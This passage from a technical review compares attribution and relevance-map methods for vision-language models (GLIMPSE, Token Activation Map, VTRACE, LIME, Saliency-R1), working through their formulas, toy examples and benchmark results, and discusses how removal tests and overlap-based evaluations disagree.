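| How to explain the output | read the CLS row | read any row, column or block |

Suppose that in LXMERT the word "ball" draws on the ball region, and CLS then draws on "ball". The region's content counts in both the "ball" row and the CLS row of Rᵗⁱ, so adding up the matrix would count it twice. In CLIP, the word and the region get a high score as a pair because the two encoders turn them into vectors that point in similar directions, and no content moves from the region to the word.

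The pairwise method does not carry over directly to LXMERT either. Its derivation assumes that each encoder's Jacobian does not depend on the other encoder's input. In a model with co-attention, changing a word also changes how the image features affect the output. The double integral therefore no longer separates into one Jacobian for the image and one for the text.

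## Answers of many words from large vision-language models

CLIP returns one similarity score and LXMERT selects one answer, but most current vision-language models generate sentences. Each token in the answer has its own relevance map, so a gradient method needs 60 backward passes to explain an answer of 60 tokens.

The words a model has already written also influence the ones that follow. Suppose a model receives a photograph of a policeman and writes, "The man is wearing a badge, so he is a police officer." The image can affect "police" through "badge" in two ways. First, the internal vectors at the position of "badge" contain image content that later positions can use. Second, the written word "badge" becomes input text for the following steps, whatever the image shows. Relevancy matrices track content through the internal vectors, but they have no entry for the choice of a word, because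 the model chooses the word after its last attention layer.

Finally, image patches and words are ranked together, and words tend to rank higher. In an example from *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model correctly counts two dogs in a photograph, but two recent attribution methods for language models put no image patch among their ten highest-scoring tokens. Many of those tokens are answer letters, punctuation and words from the question.

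### GLIMPSE: one map for a whole response

Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, extended the relevancy-matrix method to a whole response. For each written token, GLIMPSE computes (∇A ⊙ A)⁺ in every head, as in Eq. 5, but it replaces the plain average over heads with a weighted one. The weight of a head depends on

sum of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺ / sum of (∇A)⁺,

which is the head's average attention in the places where more attention would raise the token's score. The result is one matrix E per layer, with rows that add up to one.

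Layers have weights too. A layer's weight α is proportional to the size of its gradients times e^(0.2 × layer number), and the weights of all layers add up to one. The update is

R ← R + (I + αE)R.

These weights keep long routes through the network from dominating the map. Shen tested GLIMPSE on a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL with 64 layers. Before the gradients are included, the exponential factor gives the last 12 layers 91% of the weight. Because the weights add up to one, routes with a single attention step supply at least 77% of what attention adds to R. GLIMPSE includes every layer, but its maps are close to a weighted average of the late layers.

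GLIMPSE combines the image maps of all the written tokens by weighting each map by the model's probability for that token times the token's average relevance to the prompt. Suppose "mustard" has a probability of 0.9 and an average relevance of 0.3, while "glass" has a probability of 0.5 and an average relevance of 0.1. Their weights are 0.27 and 0.05, so "mustard" supplies 84% of the combined map. For the map over the question's words, GLIMPSE uses each token's average relevance to the image instead of the prompt.

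A word that the model was unsure of therefore has little effect on the combined map. In one of Shen's examples, the model describes several dishes of food and mentions, with low confidence, noodles that aren't there. To find out what led the model to write "noodles", we need the map for that word alone.

Shen compared the maps with VQA-HAT, a collection of maps showing where people looked to answer questions about images. One measure, NSS, rescales a map to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then averages it over the 5% of locations that people attended to most. Shen also removed up to 30% of the patches and measured the probability the model still assigned to its original answer.

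| Map | NSS | Rank correlation with people | Patches deleted (lower is better) | Patches restored (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevancy matrices, all layers | −0.205 | −0.153 | 0.896 | 0.194 |
| Rollout | −0.082 | −0.010 | 0.901 | 0.133 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.267 | 0.020 | 0.782 | 0.251 |
| Raw attention | 0.485 | 0.015 | 0.723 | 0.249 |
| Relevancy matrices, last 12 layers | 0.591 | 0.171 | 0.719 | 0.321 |
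| GLIMPSE | 1.014 | 0.250 | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| Human attention | – | – | 0.589 | 0.502 |

The relevancy-matrix method performs badly when applied to all 64 layers and much better when applied to only the last 12. Shen attributes this to noise from the early layers. The scale problem in Eq. 6 may also contribute, since large gradients favour long routes and a deep model has many of them. Without its depth factor, GLIMPSE's NSS falls to −0.210, so favouring late layers is essential to the method. Using a plain average over heads lowers NSS by only 0.064. Shen reports the settings that scored best, which gives GLIMPSE some advantage over the other methods.

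The human maps do best in both removal tests, although the people who made them knew nothing about the model. The model apparently often uses the same part of the image that people use to answer the question. The result also shows that GLIMPSE's ranking of patches could improve.

However, agreement with people is not the goal in itself. For the question "What type of court is this?", people mostly marked the tennis player, while GLIMPSE highlighted the orange surface and the lines. The model correctly answered that it was a clay court.

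### Token Activation Map: subtracting what earlier words explain

*Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem. The map for one word often shows objects that earlier words named. For example, when a caption mentions a plate and then a fork, the map for "fork" also highlights the plate.

Their raw map does not use attention or gradients. To choose the next token, a language model compares the final vector at the last position with a weight vector w for every token in its vocabulary. Li and colleagues make the same comparison at the image positions:

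A = (F w)⁺,

where each row of F is the final vector of one image position. A patch scores high for "fork" if its vector resembles those after which the model would write "fork".

This score measures resemblance, not influence. No later layer uses the final vectors at the image positions, so changing them would not change the answer. A high score suggests that information about a fork is present at that position, but not that the model used it to produce the answer.

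The next step estimates how much of the map comes from the context. It averages the raw maps of the prompt words and earlier answer words into a context map E. An earlier word counts for more if the vector at its position also gives the current word a high score. The method then subtracts as much of E as fits:

refined map = [filter(A − sE)]⁺, where s minimises the sum of squared differences between A and sE.

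Suppose the plate and the fork each fill one patch. The raw map for "fork" is (0.8, 0.9), and the context map, which comes mostly from "plate", is (1, 0.5). The best s is (0.8 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5) / (1² + 0.5²) = 1. Subtracting E gives (−0.2, 0.4), and removing the negative value leaves a score only for the fork.

The filter sorts the nine scores in each 3 × 3 window and averages them, giving the most weight to the middle-ranked scores. This weakens isolated bright patches, which are common in these maps.

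Li and colleagues call the subtraction "estimated causal inference", but it only removes what two maps have in common, and no step changes the input to measure the effect on the output. Subtraction can also remove too much. If the caption later calls the plate a "dish", the raw maps for the two words may be almost proportional, so subtracting one from the other leaves almost nothing. The method prevents this only for exact repeats, by giving an earlier copy of the same token a weight of zero.

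A successor, *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), reverses the weighting by giving an earlier word more weight the less its predictions resemble those for the current word. The map for "dish" would then lose less of the plate. The method also averages the maps from several transformed versions of the image in which the patch borders fall in different places.

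### Scoring nouns and function words

Li and colleagues measure plausibility in two ways. Object IoU covers nouns that match an outlined object. They apply Otsu's threshold to each noun's map, calculate its IoU with the object's outline, and average over all such nouns. Function-word IoU covers words like "and" and "the", whose maps they say should be empty. For each image, they average the nouns' thresholds and measure how much of a function word's map lies below that average.

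The table shows results for Qwen2-VL-2B on captions of COCO photographs. The combined score is the harmonic mean, calculated like F1.

| Map | Object IoU | Function-word IoU | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 5.74 | 96.5 | 10.83 |
| Raw attention | 8.2 | 92.87 | 15.07 |
| AttnLRP | 9.92 | 52.41 | 16.69 |
| CP-LRP | 9.9 | 53.97 | 16.73 |
| Grad-CAM | 21.23 | 51.93 | 30.14 |
| Token Activation Map | 27.37 | 68.44 | 39.1 |

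Neither measure is enough by itself. A method that always returned an empty map would score 100% on function words and 0% on objects, and rollout comes close to this. A plain average would place rollout (51.1%) above Token Activation Map (47.9%). The harmonic mean prevents this because it stays low when either score is low.

The function-word measure also has a weakness, because it can count a faithful map as an error. After "a dog", the model may write "and" if the photograph shows something else worth mentioning, and a full stop if it doesn't. A faithful map for "and" could then highlight the second object. Shen found that function words often have clean, meaningful maps, and therefore kept them in the combined map.

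The method's two steps improve different scores. Without either step, the raw map is equivalent to Grad-CAM in this setting and scores the same. Subtraction alone raises function-word IoU from 51.93% to 69.03% but object IoU by only about one percentage point. The filter alone raises object IoU to 24.82% and lowers function-word IoU to 43.34%. Filtering a finished map cannot add information about the model, so the filter's gains are evidence only of plausibility. The changes by Liang and colleagues raise the combined score further, to 44.45%.

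### VTRACE: adding up every path

VTRACE, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in September 2026, addresses both the influence of earlier words and the competition between image and text. It has three steps.

**Scores for pairs of tokens.** VTRACE starts from each token's value vector after the output projection. From this it subtracts the average of all tokens of the same kind, image or text. If three patches have the vectors (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 0), this leaves (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0). Let f be the remaining vector of token i, a the weight with which a later token j attends to i, and Δ the total that attention adds to j. The score is

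W(i, j) = mean over layers of [Σ over heads of a × (f · Δ)]⁺ / length of Δ.

A token scores high if a later token attends to it and its content points in the direction the later token's vector moved. A large attention weight on a near-zero value vector gives a low score.

Subtracting the average helps distinguish one patch from another, but it also removes content that the patches share. If every patch shows snow, the answer "snow" may depend on that shared content.

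**All paths.** VTRACE divides W by its largest entry to get Ŵ. The entry Ŵ(i, j) is the direct path from i to j. Ŵ² contains the sum over all paths with one token in between, Ŵ³ those with two, and so on. Since tokens draw only on earlier ones, the powers become zero once a path would need more tokens than there are, and the whole sum has a closed form:

R = γŴ + γ²Ŵ² + γ³Ŵ³ + … = (I − γŴ)⁻¹ − I.

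A γ below 1 would reduce the weight of long paths, but Yuan and colleagues use γ = 1, which gave the best results.

This example has four tokens, in this order: an image patch with a police cap, the question word "job", the reasoning word "badge" and the answer "police". Ŵ has the following entries, with sources in rows and receivers in columns.

| | "job" | "badge" | "police" |
|---|---|---|---|
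| Cap patch | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| "job" | – | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| "badge" | – | – | 1 |

Judged by its direct contribution to the answer, the cap is less important than the question word, with 0.1 against 0.4. But the cap also has three indirect paths to the answer:

through "badge": 0.6 × 1 = 0.6,
through "job": 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2,
through "job" and then "badge": 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.1.

Its total is 1. For "job", the total is 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

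VTRACE then multiplies each total by 1 plus everything that flows into the token. Nothing flows into the cap, so its score stays 1. "Job" receives 0.5 from the cap, so its score is (1 + 0.5) × 0.6 = 0.9.

This factor corrects a bias towards early tokens, which have more paths to the answer because more tokens follow them. If all entries of Ŵ were equal, the factor would make all the scores for a single answer token equal too. With the factor, however, a path counts towards the score of every token on it. The path from the cap through "job" adds to the scores of both the cap and "job", so the scores are not shares of the answer.

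**Balancing image and text.** Next, VTRACE measures how much each kind of input matters to the answer as a whole. It replaces the image tokens, the question tokens or both with padding and records how far the log-probability of the original answer falls. Suppose it falls by 6 without the image, by 4 without the question and by 8 without either. The separate losses add up to 10, which is 2 more than the joint loss, because image and question partly provide the same information. The Shapley values for two players split this overlap equally:

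image: ½ (6 + 8 − 4) = 5,
text: ½ (4 + 8 − 6) = 3.

The image scores must therefore add up to 5/3 of the text scores. In the example, the text total is 0.9, so the image total must be 1.5, and VTRACE multiplies the cap's score by 1.5. If there were many patches, VTRACE would multiply all their scores by the same factor, so their order would not change. If either Shapley value is zero or negative, VTRACE leaves the scores unchanged.

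### What counts as a path

Rollout and the relevancy matrices multiply one matrix per layer, so they include every route that takes at most one step in each layer. This contradicts Yuan and colleagues, who write that existing methods trace only direct contributions or a limited number of steps. VTRACE averages over the layers before it multiplies, so it doesn't limit the number of steps or preserve the order of the layers.

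As a result, some of the paths VTRACE counts are impossible inside the network. Content that reaches the position of "badge" in layer 30 cannot leave it in layer 5, but VTRACE counts that path like any other. Such paths might roughly stand in for the influence of the written word, which late layers produce and early layers then take as input. The formula doesn't separate the two cases, so evidence for it has to come from tests.

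### Results on Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5

Yuan and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL-8B on six visual reasoning benchmarks, and a smaller Qwen3-VL and two sizes of InternVL3.5 on three of them. They kept each model's own answers and explained each response as a whole. To test the maps, they blurred image patches and replaced question tokens with padding, in up to 20 steps, and measured the likelihood of the original response. One setting removed only image patches. The joint setting removed patches and question tokens following a single ranking of both, a comparison that the 2021 LXMERT tests lacked.

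The table gives averages over the six benchmarks for Qwen3-VL-8B, calculated from the published scores. IFR and FlashTrace, which are methods for language models, follow contributions between tokens. FlashTrace also follows them through the reasoning in a few steps.

| Map | Image only: restored (higher is better) | Image only: deleted (lower is better) | Joint: restored | Joint: deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
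| Rollout | 0.584 | 0.414 | 0.533 | 0.290 |
| IFR | 0.577 | 0.389 | 0.536 | 0.249 |
| AttnLRP | 0.585 | 0.376 | 0.549 | 0.240 |
| FlashTrace | 0.585 | 0.382 | 0.573 | 0.224 |
| VTRACE | 0.636 | 0.338 | 0.614 | 0.182 |

On this model, VTRACE did better than all seven competing methods on every benchmark. It also led in most tests on the three other models, with a few narrow exceptions. For example, on InternVL3.5-8B, rollout did slightly better when image patches were restored for visual puzzles (0.622 against 0.617). The comparison did not include the relevancy-matrix method.

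In the ablation, removing the sum over paths has the largest effect, lowering the joint score for restored tokens from 0.610 to 0.470. Removing the balancing step lowers it only to 0.602, and removing the subtraction of averages to 0.599. The small effect of balancing is also uncertain evidence, because that step uses almost the same measurement as the test.

In one photograph, an officer's cap supports the answer. Of the 176 image patches, the cap's patch ranks 164th by direct contribution and 51st along the strongest path, but 2nd when VTRACE adds all paths. This change in rank comes from the method, so it does not by itself show that the model relied on the cap. Blurring only the cap would test this more directly.

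### Should the answer stay fixed?

Li and colleagues argue that removal tests are invalid for models that write text. If we hide part of the image, the model may write a different sentence without the word we wanted to explain, and that word's probability then has no clear meaning. They also object to the computation needed to run the model again for every region and token, so they rely on overlap with outlines instead.

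Yuan and colleagues avoid the first difficulty by keeping the original answer fixed. They feed it to the model word by word, with the altered image, and measure the probability the model assigns to each word. The probability of "fork" after "a plate and a" can be computed for any image, even if the model would have written something else. Shen's removal tests also use the original answer. Changes in the text are therefore not a reason to give up removal tests.

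However, keeping the answer fixed leaves the influence of the model's own written words untested. Suppose blurring the cap would have stopped the model from writing "badge", and without "badge" it would have answered "sailor". The test keeps "badge" in the text, so "police" remains likely, and the drop in probability appears mainly at the first mention of the badge. This is a serious gap for a method meant to trace evidence through the reasoning.

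Averaging over the response also dilutes the effect. Suppose that 2 of 20 tokens depend on the image and their probability falls from 0.9 to 0.1, while the rest do not change. The geometric mean of the token probabilities falls by only 20%. If the other 18 tokens did change slightly, they could therefore affect the ranking, even if they only served grammar.

Measuring overlap with object outlines, by contrast, scores each noun separately and leaves the input intact, but it doesn't test whether the model used the object. It also can't score words such as "because" or "expensive", which have no outline.

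The choice of evaluation changes which method looks best. In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a removal test with a fixed answer on Token Activation Map and several older methods. The table shows their results, for 30% of the pixels, beside the combined IoU from Li and colleagues. Both groups used COCO captions, but on different models (Qwen2.5-VL-3B for removal, Qwen2-VL-2B for IoU).

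| Map | Combined IoU | Pixels deleted (lower is better) | Pixels restored (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 10.83 | 58.48 | 38.43 |
| Raw attention | 15.07 | 73.50 | 15.95 |
| AttnLRP | 16.69 | 52.92 | 45.67 |
| Grad-CAM | 30.14 | 78.34 | 28.02 |
| Token Activation Map | 39.1 | 73.29 | 45.24 |

Token Activation Map has more than twice the IoU of AttnLRP, but deleting its top-ranked pixels harms the model's answer much less than deleting AttnLRP's. Even rollout does better than Token Activation Map on this deletion test. When pixels are restored instead, Token Activation Map is ahead of AttnLRP at 15% and nearly equal to it at 30%. Its maps therefore mark useful evidence, but the model can keep its answer without that evidence by using other parts of the image.

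Liang and colleagues regard overlap and removal tests as complementary, which fits these results. A third test would have the model write a new answer for the altered image and check whether the conclusion changes, as *AnswerMap* did for questions with short answers. This test includes the effect of changed wording, but we must be able to compare the conclusions, so it suits an answer like "police officer" better than a long description.

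### Steering generation with relevance scores

Some researchers use relevance maps to change what a model does. In *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, Allouche and Keshet (2026) observe that models often invent objects when the text has most of the relevance. Their method, LIME, shifts relevance to the image while the model writes. It is unrelated to the older explanation method of the same name.

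Before the model generates each token, LIME computes AttnLRP scores for all input tokens. It then adds small corrections to the keys and values in every layer and adjusts these corrections in seven gradient steps. The objective rewards relevance on image tokens and penalises changes in the probabilities for the next token. LIME discards the corrections after each token and never changes the model's weights.

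On POPE, a benchmark of questions like "Is there a dog in the image?", LIME raised the average accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO photographs from 79.8% to 87.9%. The best competing method reached 87.0%. In a captioning test, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 52% to 42.7%, though the captions also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects in the images.

Any disturbance of the model could produce an improvement, so Allouche and Keshet ran controls in which they varied the target. These controls used questions about objects that were present.

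| Change during generation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 83.24% |
| More relevance on random tokens | 83.35% |
| More relevance on all image tokens (LIME) | 90.44% |
| More relevance on the object's region | 92.12% |
| Less relevance on all image tokens | 82.65% |
| Less relevance on the object's region | 79.82% |

Random targets have almost no effect, and the object's region has the largest effect in both directions. This is good evidence that AttnLRP scores are connected to what the model uses, and better evidence than a rise in the relevance scores, which LIME optimises directly.

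However, "yes" is the correct answer to every question in this set, so a correction that made the model answer "yes" more often would also raise accuracy. There is also a clear gain on the full benchmark, which includes absent objects, so a bias towards "yes" cannot explain the whole improvement, though it could explain part of the differences in the table.

The controls also change the target tokens but not the relevance method. LIME can work even if the scores only roughly track the image's influence. Repeating the experiment with gradients or raw attention instead of AttnLRP would show whether a more faithful map brings a larger gain.

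### Maps as a training reward

Gong and colleagues use a map to train the model in their method, Saliency-R1. A patch's score is the sum, over all layers and heads, of what its value vectors add directly to the score of a generated token. To include the reasoning, they multiply the attention from reasoning tokens to the image by the attention from answer tokens to the reasoning. The map ignores other indirect effects, and they concede that it may be less faithful than maps based on gradients or removal. They chose it because it needs no extra run of the model, and it did well in their removal test, scoring 50.34 for deletion and 45.22 for restoration.

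The training data consists of 8,080 questions with boxes around the part of the image that matters. The model writes eight answers to each question, and training favours those with above-average reward. The reward depends on whether the answer is correct, whether it has the right format, and what share of the map lies inside the box.

With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share inside the box rose from 19.3% to 30.1%, which was to be expected because training rewarded it. The gain in accuracy is more informative, averaging 1.5% across nine benchmarks over a model trained on the same data without the reward for the map.

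Training on the map helps the model, but this doesn't establish that the map shows what the model uses. When Gong and colleagues replaced their map with plain attention weights, which have known faults as a map, the model still did better than without a map reward, though not as well as with the original map. The boxes contain human knowledge about where the evidence is, and even a rough map can pass some of it on. The original map's advantage over plain attention is weak evidence that a better map helps more.

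Yuan and colleagues also used their VTRACE scores in training, giving the highest-scoring 40% of tokens in each response 1.5 times the usual weight. Qwen3-VL-4B then averaged 65.3% accuracy on eight benchmarks, compared with 64.0% after ordinary training. They report no comparison with a random 40% of the tokens, so the gain may come partly from the uneven weighting itself. They also ranked response tokens, not image patches, so the experiment provides no evidence about the patch scores.

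A more direct check of Saliency-R1 would be to measure how much accuracy drops when the boxed region is covered, both before and after training. If the model has learned to use that region, the drop should be larger after training. If the map has moved into the box but the drop is the same, training has probably changed the map more than the evidence the model relies on.
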